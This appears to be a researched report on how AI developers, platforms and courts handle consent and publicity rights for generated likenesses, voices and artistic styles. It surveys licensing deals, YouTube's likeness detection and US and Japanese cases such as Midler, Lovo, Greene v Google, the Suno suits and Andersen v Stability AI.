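Sora let people put themselves into videos through an opt-in feature, first called "cameo" and later "characters". OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes how it worked shortly before the product closed in April. Users made a character with their own face and voice, chose who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. They could see and delete every video that included the character, even other people's drafts. Optional settings restricted embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance.

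By then Sora also accepted photographs of friends and relatives if the uploader declared that the people pictured had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to videos made from these photographs than to videos made with characters, perhaps because an uploader can make a false declaration.

ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning company, sells access to famous voices through its Iconic Marketplace, which it launched in November 2025 with Michael Caine and more than 25 others. A customer describes the project, its audience and its intended use. The rights holder then approves or rejects the project, which can take several weeks. After approval, the two sides sign a contract that should define the permitted uses, territory and duration, according to ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*. The company's announcement of the Caine deal mentions no fee.

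Matthew McConaughey made a different kind of deal at the same time. ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Adds Well-Known Voices to Its Iconic Marketplace* (2025) reported that he was investing in ElevenLabs and would use its technology for a Spanish audio version of his newsletter. He keeps control of what his replica says, whereas Caine's voice is available for other people's scripts. McConaughey is not among the marketplace's 39 voices. Thirteen of those belong to fictional characters, such as Mr. Potato Head, and most of the 26 real people are dead.

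In music, the contracts are mainly between AI companies and record labels. Warner Music settled its lawsuit against the song generator Suno in November 2025, a week after making a deal with Suno's rival Udio. The companies said that artists would have "full control over whether and how" Suno used their names, likenesses, voices and compositions in new songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. Complete Music Update noted that Warner would seek creators' consent only for using a voice or likeness in the output and for remixing songs. On that account, Suno would need a Warner singer's consent to imitate her voice, but perhaps not to train on her recordings.

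Suno released its licensed models in September 2026. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reported that the company had trained them on Warner's music and its own users' data, and that it planned to retire its older models. Suno shares revenue with rights holders but did not disclose the terms. Under the deal, it also planned to stop free users from downloading songs and to cap downloads for most paying users, according to Net Influencer.

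### YouTube's search for copies

YouTube's likeness detection looks for replicas after they are uploaded, whichever model made them. The company announced the project with the talent agency CAA in December 2024 and opened it to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025. It extended access to a pilot group of politicians and journalists in March 2026 and to all creators aged 18 or over in May (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*).

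People who enrol submit a government photo ID and a short video of their face, which YouTube turns into a mathematical template. The system compares each new upload with the templates once and does not search older videos. When it finds a match, the enrolled person can request removal or leave the video up. YouTube may reject a request, for example because the video is a parody.

Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a claim that blocks the video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the four grounds on which an uploader can dispute the claim: the person consented, the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, the video was not altered or made with AI, or the person does not appear in it. Labelling the video as AI-made is not a defence.

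YouTube has begun to cover voices too. In September, Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, described voice matching as an extra layer to make face matching more accurate. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, says that on 4 December YouTube began introducing a tool that searches for imitations of participating artists' singing voices.

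### Matching the right person

A list of names needs no biometric data, but it also affects people who share a listed name. Chris Evans is the name of both an American film star and a British broadcaster, so if the film star opted out, a simple name filter would block the broadcaster too. The Human Consent Registry's profession field could help if the prompt makes clear which man the user means.

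Matching faces requires a reference face and proof that it belongs to the person enrolling. Without an identity check, a prankster could enrol as a celebrity and try to remove the celebrity's own videos. But creators have disliked handing over their government ID, TechRadar reported. YouTube keeps the verification video, the person's legal name and the template for up to three years after the person last signs in, but deletes this data if they leave the scheme. It says it won't train generative models on the data without consent.

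YouTube has to scan every face in a new video, including children's, to find the people who enrolled. It says it immediately discards the data on everyone else.

A generator's output filter would need similar references. Either every developer would hold its own copies, or one central service would do the matching for all of them. A leak from either would harm the people who had done the most to protect themselves, and they could not change their faces the way they could change a password.

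Lookalikes need a separate rule, because a man who resembles a film star should be able to license his own face. YouTube lets an uploader argue that a video doesn't show the person it is claimed to show, which helps if the reviewer can tell the two people apart. A Japanese ruling of September 2026 suggests a test based on intention. The operator of a TikTok account argued that the AI voice in his videos only sounded like the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda. Yamaguchi reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* that the Tokyo District Court still found that the account had infringed Tsuda's publicity rights, because the account was obviously intended to exploit his voice's commercial appeal. This test would allow most accidental resemblances, but an output filter can't measure intention.

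### Speaking for the dead

Dead people cannot enrol in an opt-out register, so whoever runs it has to rely on other people's claims to represent them. During the dispute over Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI said that estate owners and authorised representatives could ask it to exclude a person from Sora. Fortune noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would decide who counted as a historical figure. Heirs may also disagree, and someone then has to decide whose request the developer should follow.

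ElevenLabs recruited some estates through CMG Worldwide, an agency that manages the rights of famous people. Its catalogue includes Thomas Edison, who died in 1931. His publicity right would have expired in 1951 under Virginia's rule but would last until 2031 under Indiana's. ElevenLabs tells customers that using a celebrity's voice requires permission from the person or their estate. For someone who died that long ago, a customer may be paying for permission the law does not require.

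*Postmortem Privacy*, a law review article, observes that the market in dead people's likenesses is growing even for ordinary people. Few of them have an agency or a formal estate manager. A register could let people leave instructions while they are alive, so a developer would at least not have to choose between a widow and a brother who disagree.

### Who gets a say, and at what price

Critics object that these systems mainly serve people who are already famous or organised. King's estate and Bryan Cranston's union got OpenAI to tighten Sora. YouTube developed its detection with a talent agency and opened it to all adult creators more than a year after the first tests. Celebrities can use it without a YouTube channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026), but other people need to own or manage one. People who don't know that a picture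 of them exists also have no reason to enrol.

Supporters reply that registers give unknown people an option they lacked before. A person without an agent can join the Human Consent Registry directly and free of charge, according to its launch announcement on the Nelson Meers Foundation's site. YouTube's detection tool also partly answers the complaint that people may not know about fakes of themselves, because an enrolled teacher no longer has to find one by chance. The tool works for videos posted publicly on YouTube, but it does little about a picture that pupils share in a private chat, and nobody under 18 can enrol.

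Critics also fear that performers will use refusal to obtain fees. An actor who doesn't mind being depicted still has a reason to opt out if he hopes to sell a licence later. Venable warns that performers could be harmed too if a studio or distributor made broad AI permissions a condition of work, and "allowed with terms" became a routine concession in contracts. An unknown actor would find it much harder to refuse than Michael Caine would.

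Charging for a replica is reasonable when the replica replaces paid work. If Caine can charge to narrate an advertisement in person, he should be able to charge when a customer uses his replica instead. Fees are harder to defend for satire and history, which the law often allows without permission. ElevenLabs says that approval depends partly on "brand fit", so a film-maker who wanted a critical portrait would probably not get a licence at any price. YouTube's system lets people block a video but offers them no share of its revenue, so they have less reason to use refusals to make money.

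### What the lists would decide

If the actor had licensed his likeness for the shoe advert, the marketer could give the developer a licence number and the model could draw him. If he had granted no licence and was not listed in any register, the model would draw him under an opt-out system and refuse under an opt-in system.

The senator could block the cartoonist's caricature if the model followed her choice without exceptions. To prevent this, supporters of this view would have to adopt a parody exception from the law or from a policy like YouTube's, and the developer would again have to judge what counts as satire.

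The publisher could keep the warm narrator unless the broadcaster had registered her voice and an output filter matched the narrator's voice to it. The publisher might then argue that the resemblance was accidental, or license another voice to avoid the dispute.

The café owner would probably get the poster. The Human Consent Registry began with personal identity and planned a separate register for creative works, but neither clearly covers style. The illustrator could at most ask developers to block her name in prompts.

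The history teacher would have to ask the civil-rights leader's estate, which might take weeks to answer, charge a fee or refuse. If the leader had no organised estate, a model under an opt-out system would make the film at once, while one under an opt-in system might never make it because nobody could give permission.

The request to undress the classmate in a photo is the hardest for an opt-out system, because she has almost certainly never registered. An opt-in system would refuse the request only if it required her own verified consent rather than the uploader's word. Supporters of opt-out lists therefore need a flat ban on such pictures, so the developer or the state would decide these cases.

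## Does a model that resembles a person infringe that person's rights?

A register or a licence gives a performer more bargaining power if she could also win in court without it. In the main cases about AI-made voices and likenesses, US courts have so far decided only preliminary questions. They have relied heavily on older rulings about companies that used human impersonators to closely imitate a famous person without using the person's own face or voice.

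### Soundalikes and a robot

In 1985 Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler's manager whether she would sing in a car commercial, and he said no. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's recording of "Do You Want to Dance". The agency had a licence for the song, and the commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

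The trial judge ruled for Ford, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). It held that California's publicity statute did not help Midler, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's own. But under the state's judge-made law, a company that deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product has taken something that doesn't belong to it. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

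A publisher that asks a speech generator for a warm narrator and happens to get a voice like a famous broadcaster's has not deliberately imitated anyone. Its position would be much weaker if it had first asked the broadcaster, been turned down, and then adjusted the generator until the voice sounded like her. Scarlett Johansson said OpenAI had asked her to voice ChatGPT before it released the Sky voice, which invites a comparison with Midler. OpenAI replied that it had cast the actress behind Sky before it contacted Johansson. If so, the request is weaker evidence that OpenAI set out to copy her.

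The singer Tom Waits refused on principle to appear in advertisements. In 1988 an agency working for Frito-Lay made a radio commercial for corn chips with a musician who could reproduce his gravelly voice. A jury awarded Waits more than $2 million, and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the award in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). The trial judge had told the jurors that, for Waits to win, people who knew his voice had to have believed he was singing, not just been reminded of him. That instruction separated his voice from his style of singing, which other people were free to copy.

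The same court had been less strict a week earlier, in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside a board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Nobody would have mistaken the robot for the programme's hostess, Vanna White. The court agreed that it was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but held that the judge-made right protects a person's identity however an advertiser evokes it. The wig or the board alone would have done little to identify White, but together they pointed to her. She later won $403,000.

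One judge on the panel, Arthur Alarcón, dissented from the publicity ruling because the props belonged to White's role, not to White herself. Alex Kozinski wrote a longer dissent in 1993, when the full court declined to rehear the case. He objected that the ruling had made it unlawful for an advertiser merely to remind the public of a celebrity. He thought the court had created a right with none of the limits of copyright, which leaves ideas free, allows parody and other fair uses, and eventually expires. He added that California's rule would restrict advertisers in every state because they run the same campaign everywhere.

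Kozinski's objection matters more for generative models than it did for Samsung, which knew whom its robot resembled. A user may ask for a cheerful blonde woman turning letters on a game show without thinking of White, and the developer may never have thought of her either. A filter strict enough to comply with *White* would need a list of every celebrity's costumes, props and catchphrases, and it would block many pictures that depict no particular person. *Waits* suggests a narrower rule for voices, under which the developer would need to worry only about outputs that listeners would mistake for the real person.

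All three companies were advertising something, so the rulings apply quite directly to the marketer who publishes a picture of an actor in the company's new running shoe. They offer much less guidance on the cartoonist or the history teacher.

### The transformative-use test

The artist Gary Saderup made a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges and sold prints and T-shirts of it. The company that owned the comedians' publicity rights sued him. He argued that the First Amendment protected his drawing, which was neither an advertisement nor a forgery.

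In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court accepted that publicity rights can conflict with free speech and borrowed an idea from copyright law to resolve the conflict. Under its transformative-use test, a court considers whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the raw materials of an original work or essentially the whole work. The test protects an artist who has added enough new expression, but not one who has only reproduced the celebrity skilfully.

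In a close case, a court can also consider where the work's market value mainly comes from. If it comes from something other than the celebrity's fame, such as the artist's skill or reputation, the work will usually be protected. Saderup lost because his portrait was literal and people bought it for the Stooges. The court suggested that Andy Warhol's silkscreens of celebrities might be protected, since Warhol had used the images to comment on celebrity.

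The California Supreme Court applied its test again in 2003. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter had sued over a comic book in which two singing brothers named Autumn were half human and half worm. The Winters lost because the comic had turned them into something new. That year, Missouri's highest court used a different test for another comic, in which a gangster shared the name of the hockey player Tony Twist. The court considered whether the publisher had mainly exploited the commercial value of Twist's name, and let his claim go ahead. A developer that serves both states would have to satisfy both tests.

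Two appeals courts applied the California test to video games in 2013. Electronic Arts made American college football games in which users could play as avatars of real student athletes. It left out the athletes' names, but Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers quarterback, recognised his height, weight, shirt number and wristband in one avatar. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013), the Third Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one, because the avatar played college football in a stadium, as he had.

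Electronic Arts pointed out that users could change an avatar's appearance. The majority gave that little weight, because otherwise a company could copy anyone and escape liability by adding an editing menu. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result two months later in the case of another quarterback, Sam Keller. A dissenting judge in each case thought the majority should have considered the creativity of the whole game instead of one avatar.

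### Why the test does not fit a tool

Courts designed the test for a finished work such as a drawing or a game. With an image generator, a court has no finished work to examine until someone types a prompt. One user may ask for a plain portrait of an actor, which would probably fail the test. Another may ask the same model to draw the actor as a gargoyle on a cathedral, and that image would probably pass.

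The developer of a general image generator would have a good defense if a court followed the dissenting judges in the football cases and looked at the whole product, because real people appear in only a small share of its output. The majorities looked at the likeness instead, and under that approach the developer's liability could depend on millions of pictures it has never seen.

It is also unclear whose creativity counts. In *Hart* the company supplied a realistic avatar of an athlete, which the user could then alter. With the gargoyle, the user supplied the idea and the developer's model turned it into a picture. A court might credit the user with the transformation, which would protect the user but not necessarily the developer. Or it might treat the picture as a single piece of speech, protected whoever is sued. The football rulings don't settle this, because in those cases the company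 had copied the athlete before users changed anything.

Developers try to make their models accurate, but accuracy counts against them under this test. A generator that draws a distorted senator has arguably transformed her more than one that draws her perfectly. The history teacher's film is meant to be accurate, and a documentary with the same content would normally need no one's consent. Yet under *Comedy III*, the film's realistic depiction of a civil-rights leader giving a speech looks like the whole of the work. A California appeal court avoided a similar result in 2018, when it rejected Olivia de Havilland's claim over a television drama that portrayed her realistically.

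The question about market value favours general-purpose developers. Few people subscribe to ChatGPT because it can draw one particular actor. A voice-cloning service that sells a famous singer's voice would find it much harder to show that its revenue comes from something other than that voice.

A developer following the test would have to apply it before the picture existed. A prompt filter could allow the gargoyle and block the portrait, since the prompt's wording usually makes the difference clear. But it would then also block a student's ordinary portrait of a president, which is lawful for other reasons. This may be why the published policies of OpenAI and Google rely on deception or authenticity, which have little to do with transformation.

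### Lehrman and Sage against Lovo

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage brought the case that has so far produced the most detailed US ruling on AI voice clones. Lovo bought their recordings through the freelance website Fiverr, paying Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. Lehrman asked the anonymous buyer to guarantee that the recordings would be used only for a research project, and the buyer agreed. The two actors later heard what seemed to be Lehrman's voice on a podcast, reading words he had never recorded.

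In *Opinion and Order* (2025), Oetken, a federal judge in New York, decided which of the actors' claims could go ahead, assuming everything they alleged was true. He dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims but kept the claims under the state's publicity statute. Rebecca Tushnet called the opinion a "useful map" in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP, rejecting TM and (most) copyright theories* (2025), though she did not endorse every detail.

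On trademark, Oetken accepted that a voice can identify the source of a product as a brand name does, even if the speaker is not a celebrity. But Lovo's customers were buying the voices themselves. He compared the case with one about a baseball calendar that included three photographs of Babe Ruth. Ruth's daughters lost because the pictures showed what was in the calendar and did not suggest that Ruth had produced or sponsored it.

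Oetken also worried about people whose voices are naturally similar. The federal trademark statute requires neither knowledge nor intent, so if it protected a voice as such, Lehrman could sue a new voice actor who happened to sound like him. Trademark rights can also be sold. Oetken cited a case in which the explorer Jacques Cousteau had assigned his rights to a society he founded, and the society successfully sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness.

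The copyright claims over Lovo's output failed because federal law gives the owner of a sound recording no right to stop someone from making a new recording that imitates it, however closely. Sage could continue with one claim because Lovo had played part of her actual recording in a presentation to investors. Oetken dismissed the claim over training because the actors had not explained how training worked or what it copied, but he let them try again, as a California judge had done for the artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI*.

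That left Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law, which Lovo argued did not cover digital copies of living people because the legislature had added a separate rule in 2021 for digital replicas of dead performers. Oetken rejected this. New York's highest court had already said, in a 2018 case that the actress Lindsay Lohan brought over a video game, that a computer-generated image could count as a "portrait", so the legislature had no need to mention living people again. Lohan lost because the character she complained about was a generic young woman at the beach whom nobody could reasonably identify as her.

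Oetken also held that selling the clones under made-up names did not excuse the use of real voices. Courts had dismissed earlier claims over fictional characters who shared a few traits with a real person, but the actors alleged that Lovo had copied their entire voices. They had statements from colleagues who recognised the clones, and Lovo had advertised voices "practically indistinguishable" from the originals.

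A claim under the New York statute normally expires one year after the first publication. In his ruling on time limits, Oetken thought that a voice generator might be different, because it keeps producing new clips and each may count as a new publication. On that reasoning, other developers could still be sued over a model more than a year after its release.

Lovo had promised paying subscribers full commercial rights to what they made. Oetken found that New York's publicity law could make those subscribers liable too, so the actors could also pursue a claim that Lovo had misled consumers. A similar promise from an image generator's provider may not give a marketer the right to use a real person's likeness.

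Lovo's own choices made its defence harder. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami point out in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* that Lovo could have paid for commercial rights through Fiverr but did not. Lovo also did not argue that the First Amendment protected the clones, so Oetken had no reason to apply any free-speech test.

### A voice is not a recording

Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with two AI hosts. Journalists and users told David Greene, who has hosted several programmes on National Public Radio, that the male host sounded like him. In his *Complaint*, Greene (2026) accused Google of "deliberate acts of theft". He alleges that the host has his tone, cadence and mannerisms, and that his decades of broadcasts provided good training data. Google says the voice belongs to a professional actor it hired, according to Vondran (2026), in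 *AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court*.

Greene sued in California state court under state law. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that he was really complaining about copied broadcasts and that federal copyright law therefore displaced his claims. This kind of preemption could protect developers against many voice claims.

Courts in the western states use a two-part test to decide whether copyright law displaces a state claim. The claim must concern the kind of material that copyright covers, and the state right must be equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights. In *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Charles Breyer found that Google had not met the first part, so he did not need to consider the second. He sent the case back to state court in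 July.

Breyer distinguished between what goes into a model and what comes out. Greene mentioned copying only to explain how Google might have obtained his voice. His complaint was that the finished product sounded like him. Breyer wrote that the claims were "just like those in *Midler*, but with AI rather than a voice actor". When Google objected that Midler's imitator had been human, Breyer replied that the *Midler* court had been concerned with imitation in general.

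Google relied on older cases that performers had lost. In one, the singer Debra Laws sued over a sample of her recording. In another, actors sued over the distribution of a film they had appeared in. Copyright law displaced both claims because each concerned a particular recorded performance. Breyer explained that a voice is different because no recording can contain all of it.

A company that replays a singer's actual recording with the copyright owner's permission may be safe from her publicity claim, while a company that generates a new song in her voice is not. This slightly odd distinction makes more sense given that she normally consented to the recording and was paid for it, but had no say in the new song.

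Breyer's reasoning also affects how developers can protect themselves. If the claim is about the output, leaving Greene's broadcasts out of the training data would not by itself defeat the claim, although it would help Google show that it did not imitate him deliberately. An output filter that compared the host's voice with those of well-known broadcasters would address the complaint more directly.

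People who complain mainly about training could have more difficulty. Book narrators and others have sued Google and Meta, alleging that the companies used their voices to develop AI systems. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that both companies asked federal judges in the summer to dismiss the cases. A narrator who objects only to the use of her audiobooks as training data is objecting to copying, and Breyer noted that even Greene's unfair-competition claim would be displaced to the extent it relied on copying alone.

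His order is not a strong precedent. It decided only which court should hear the case, and federal judges must resolve doubts about that in favour of the state court. But once the case returned to state court, a judge there also ruled against Google. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October the California judge overruled the company's demurrer, an argument that the plaintiff would have no case even if his facts were true.

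Greene still has to prove those facts, and his arguments conflict. His best way to stay clear of copyright law is to argue that the host merely sounds like him. But *Midler* held that California's publicity statute covers only a person's actual voice, so his statutory claim would be stronger if he proved that Google built the host from his recordings. If Google did hire an actor, Greene's best remaining claim is probably the judge-made one, and he would have to show that Google chose or directed the actor in order to imitate him.

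Vondran lists the evidence that could decide this, including the actor's instructions, the training data, and any internal messages that mention Greene or public radio. A relaxed public-radio manner would not be enough, because many broadcasters share it. The same evidence would matter to the publisher with the warm narrator. A developer that keeps good records of how it cast and trained each voice could answer such a claim more cheaply than one that must reconstruct the process years later.

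### Names in prompts

Lovo and Google each offered particular voices, so they could listen to them first, but Suno's song generator can produce a different singer for every prompt. In a class action filed in a Massachusetts federal court, Jason Isbell and other musicians mainly complain that users can type an artist's name and get songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke the artist. The musicians rely on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026).

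In early November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the user, not Suno, writes the prompt; that its system replaces artists' names with descriptions of a genre; that its training data has no field for an artist's name; and that nobody owns a style. If the replacement works as Suno describes, the model never receives Isbell's name.

The musicians could also use the replacement against Suno, because someone or something at the company must have associated Jason Isbell with particular sounds to turn his name into a useful description. Under *White*, evoking a person without using their name can be enough to infringe their rights. Under the standard the jury applied in *Waits*, the musicians would need songs in which listeners mistake the voice for the real singer's, but a description such as "Southern rock with thoughtful lyrics" would often produce a voice that sounds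 like nobody in particular. The outcome may therefore depend more on how the songs sound than on how the prompts are worded.

On 24 November the musicians amended their complaint to add 16 acts, including The Chicks, and to cover Suno's latest model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The musicians allege that the new model still imitates named artists. If so, licensing the recordings has not solved the problem, since a record company may own a recording without owning the singer's identity.

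The next day, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss, which was aimed at a complaint that had already been replaced. The judge did not rule on any of Suno's arguments, and Suno can make them again, though some headlines made the denial sound like a victory for the musicians.

Elvis Presley's estate and the companies that control his music sued Suno in a California federal court on 6 November under copyright law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*, reported that the plaintiffs had submitted nearly 50 recorded examples and wanted Suno to destroy unauthorised copies, including those in its datasets. Suno replied that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names or songs and screens the audio and lyrics that users upload.

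If the examples show that names were unnecessary, they would expose a weakness in any filter based on names. They may also help the court separate copyright claims from voice claims. A song that reproduces part of a Presley recording falls under copyright law. A new song in a voice that listeners recognise as his would test Tennessee's definition of a voice, which expressly includes simulations. The estate might also invoke the act's rule on toolmakers, though Suno can answer that its product exists to make songs of every kind.

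A suit filed in 2026 against Grammarly, which sells writing software, concerns its use of real writers' names. Publicity statutes such as New York's and California's expressly protect names, so nobody has to decide whether the output sounds like the writer. A novelist who objects to her name being used to label AI-written advice therefore has a simpler claim than one who finds that a chatbot can imitate her prose. A developer can avoid the claim over names by leaving real names out of its menus and advertisements, but users could still ask for a passage in the novelist's style.

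### The Tokyo ruling

Japan has no statute on the use of a person's voice. Its Supreme Court recognised publicity rights in names and portraits in 2012, and on 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court extended the same reasoning to voices. The voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda had sued the company that operates TikTok over more than 180 videos on urban legends and the paranormal, narrated by an AI voice that resembled his. The account that posted them had more than 200,000 subscribers, and Yamaguchi reported that viewers often commented on the similarity.

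The presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, compared a voice to a portrait as a symbol of individual personality. Her test was whether there was an obvious intention to exploit the voice's commercial appeal. The defendant had argued that the videos did not harm Tsuda's reputation. By Takahashi's reasoning, that would not be a defence, because the wrong lies in profiting from the voice.

Tsuda still lost, because he had asked for the videos to be deleted and the account had already closed. Reports of the ruling differ. Yamaguchi quoted Takahashi as applying the rule to Tsuda's voice, while The Tokyo Ticker reported that the court had set out a general rule without deciding whether anyone had infringed his rights. If the second report is right, lawyers can cite the reasoning, but it did not affect the result.

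Takahashi's rule resembles the one in *Midler* because both depend on an intention to profit from a particular voice. The Japanese rule is broader in one respect, since it applied to the content of entertainment videos, and Tsuda did not have to show that anyone had used his voice to advertise a product. Tsuda sued the platform that carried the clips, so the court did not decide whether the voice generator's maker would be liable.

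### What would settle a developer's liability

The law is fairly clear when a company deliberately imitates a famous person to sell something. In California, the company is liable even if it hires a human soundalike, and nothing in the recent rulings suggests that using AI would excuse it. The shoe company would probably lose to the actor whichever model drew the picture. It is also settled that copyright does not cover a voice as such, so singers must rely mainly on state law.

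The AI cases have added less to the law than their publicity suggests. Lehrman, Sage and Greene have won rulings that their claims can go forward if the facts they allege are true, but neither ruling found that a clone or a preset voice infringed anyone's rights. The musicians suing Suno have not yet won a ruling that their claims can go forward.

The most important open question for developers is whether they "use" a likeness when a general-purpose model produces it at a user's request. *Lovo* does not settle this, because the company created and named the two clones itself. Greene's case could reach the California Supreme Court, whose reading of the state's publicity law would be authoritative. But Google chose the NotebookLM host, so a ruling against Google would mainly affect how companies choose preset voices.

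Isbell's case comes closest to addressing this question. Suno disputes responsibility for its users' prompts, and the musicians say its precautions fail. If the judge ruled that the prompt is the user's act alone, developers would have much less legal reason to block names. If the judge instead held Suno responsible for what its model adds to the prompt, image and video companies would have to assume the same reasoning applied to faces.

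Even then, a federal judge in Massachusetts would only be predicting how the courts of other states would read their own laws. Decisions by the highest courts of California, New York and Tennessee would be more authoritative, particularly if the developer also raised a First Amendment defence. Those courts would then have to decide whether the expression in a generated picture belongs to the user, the developer or both. A settlement would leave these questions undecided, and both sides have reasons to want one. Suno has already settled with Warner, and a musician offered a share of the revenue may prefer that to years of appeals.

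## Can a style belong to anyone?

Suno's argument that nobody owns a style is a fair summary of copyright law. But artists have found three ways to sue over imitations of their style. They can challenge the copying used to train the model, accuse a company of using their name or recognisable look to mislead buyers, or claim publicity rights in the style itself. The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, have tried all three.

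### What copyright leaves free

An illustrator's copyright covers what she put into a particular picture, such as a fox in a red scarf reading under a street lamp, but not the habits she brings to every picture, such as a thick ink line, a palette of orange and grey, and hand-drawn capitals. If a café owner's poster uses those habits to show a badger pouring coffee, the illustrator can show infringement only by finding a picture of hers whose details the poster copies. She probably can't do that if she never drew anything like the badger.

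The rule leaves other artists free to learn by borrowing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, give the example of a thousand people who write romances after reading Barbara Cartland. They compete with her without infringing her copyright.

AI companies use the same rule in their defence. EVOX Productions is suing several of them over about 104,000 car photographs. In October 2026 three of the companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that their models' outputs copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026).

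### The artists' publicity claims

In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen, the painter Kelly McKernan and the illustrator Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, which distributes the image model Stable Diffusion; Midjourney; and DeviantArt, an art-sharing site with its own generator. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists the original claims, which included copyright infringement through pictures made "in the style" of the artists and violations of the right of publicity under both California statute and judge-made law.

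In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed everything except the claim that Stability had copied pictures to train its model. He let the artists amend their complaint but told them to give facts showing how each company had violated their publicity rights. They replaced the publicity claims with trademark claims against Midjourney, so the case will probably not decide whether a recognisable style can be part of an artist's persona.

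An artist would find it difficult to claim a style under the right of publicity. Vanna White won against Samsung because its robot reminded viewers of her, but a painting of a demon in Gerald Brom's style depicts the demon and suggests Brom only as the person who might have painted it. Copyright law also already governs the copying of paintings. Even if the claim survived that objection, the artist could still lose on First Amendment grounds. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, state courts use at least five tests to balance publicity rights against free speech.

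The artists came close to testing the idea in 2024. They argued that Stability had unjustly enriched itself through its product's ability to mimic their style, and that this claim concerned their "artistic personas" more than their works. Judge Orrick found that they had not made that argument in their complaint. They had objected there to the use of their works, so federal copyright law displaced the claim. He let them amend it once more, but by October 2026 only copyright and trademark claims remained.

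### Copying during training

The amended complaint added seven artists and a fourth company, Runway. Orrick's August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024), let the copyright claims against all four companies go ahead.

The simplest of these claims is about copying images for training. Stability, Runway and Midjourney allegedly trained models on the dataset LAION-5B, while DeviantArt only used a model that Stability had trained. LAION-5B lists the web addresses of five billion images but does not contain the images, so anyone who trains on it must first download copies. The artists say this copying infringed their rights, whether or not the model later imitated them.

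They also argue that the trained model contains copies. Stability's chief executive had said the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. This can't be literally true, because two gigabytes divided among five billion pictures leaves less than half a byte for each, too little to store a single letter. A model can still reproduce some pictures, especially those that appear many times in its training data. DeviantArt cited a study by Nicholas Carlini that looked for copies of 350,000 heavily duplicated images and found 109 near-copies, or about one in 3,200. Orrick declined to weigh that result before the parties had gathered evidence.

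The artists had also typed their own names into Midjourney and attached the resulting pictures to their complaint. Orrick found that the pictures made it more plausible that Midjourney had trained on the artists' work, though he did not treat them as proof of infringement. A developer that blocks artists' names makes this kind of evidence harder to collect.

The order allowed the artists to begin demanding documents from the companies. Butterick, one of their lawyers, cautioned in *The end of the beginning* that "this doesn't mean we win."

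### Midjourney's list of 4,700 names

The trademark claims came from Midjourney's own publicity. Its chief executive, David Holz, posted what he called "our style list" on Discord, the chat platform where people used the generator, with a link to a spreadsheet of 4,700 artists' names. Five artists on the list, including Andersen, Ortiz and Brom, sued for false endorsement. They say Holz promoted the list as a guide to the styles the product could produce, and that Midjourney also displayed users' pictures incorporating the artists' names in a public "showcase".

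Midjourney answered that the list was accurate, since nobody disputed that its model recognised the artists. It also argued that people were unlikely to think the artists had signed up, because Holz had said the names came from Wikipedia and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Orrick would not consider Holz's comment at such an early stage. He held that the evidence would have to show whether a reasonable consumer would see the list and the showcase as an endorsement.

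Midjourney has a reasonable defence. US courts have long allowed a seller to say truthfully that its product copies a design nobody owns, even if it names the designer. A list headed "styles our model can imitate" might fall under that rule. The artists' case will be stronger if they can show, perhaps with a survey, that people thought the artists had approved the product.

The same five artists brought a second trademark claim, over trade dress, the overall look by which buyers recognise who made a product. Andersen described hers as simple, cartoony work, often strictly black and white, particularly a comic about a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. Julia Kaye claimed three-panel black-and-white comics, loosely inked with a thin pen of constant width, each showing a small moment from her life. Grzegorz Rutkowski claimed "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical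 painting style", a description that also fits the work of many other painters.

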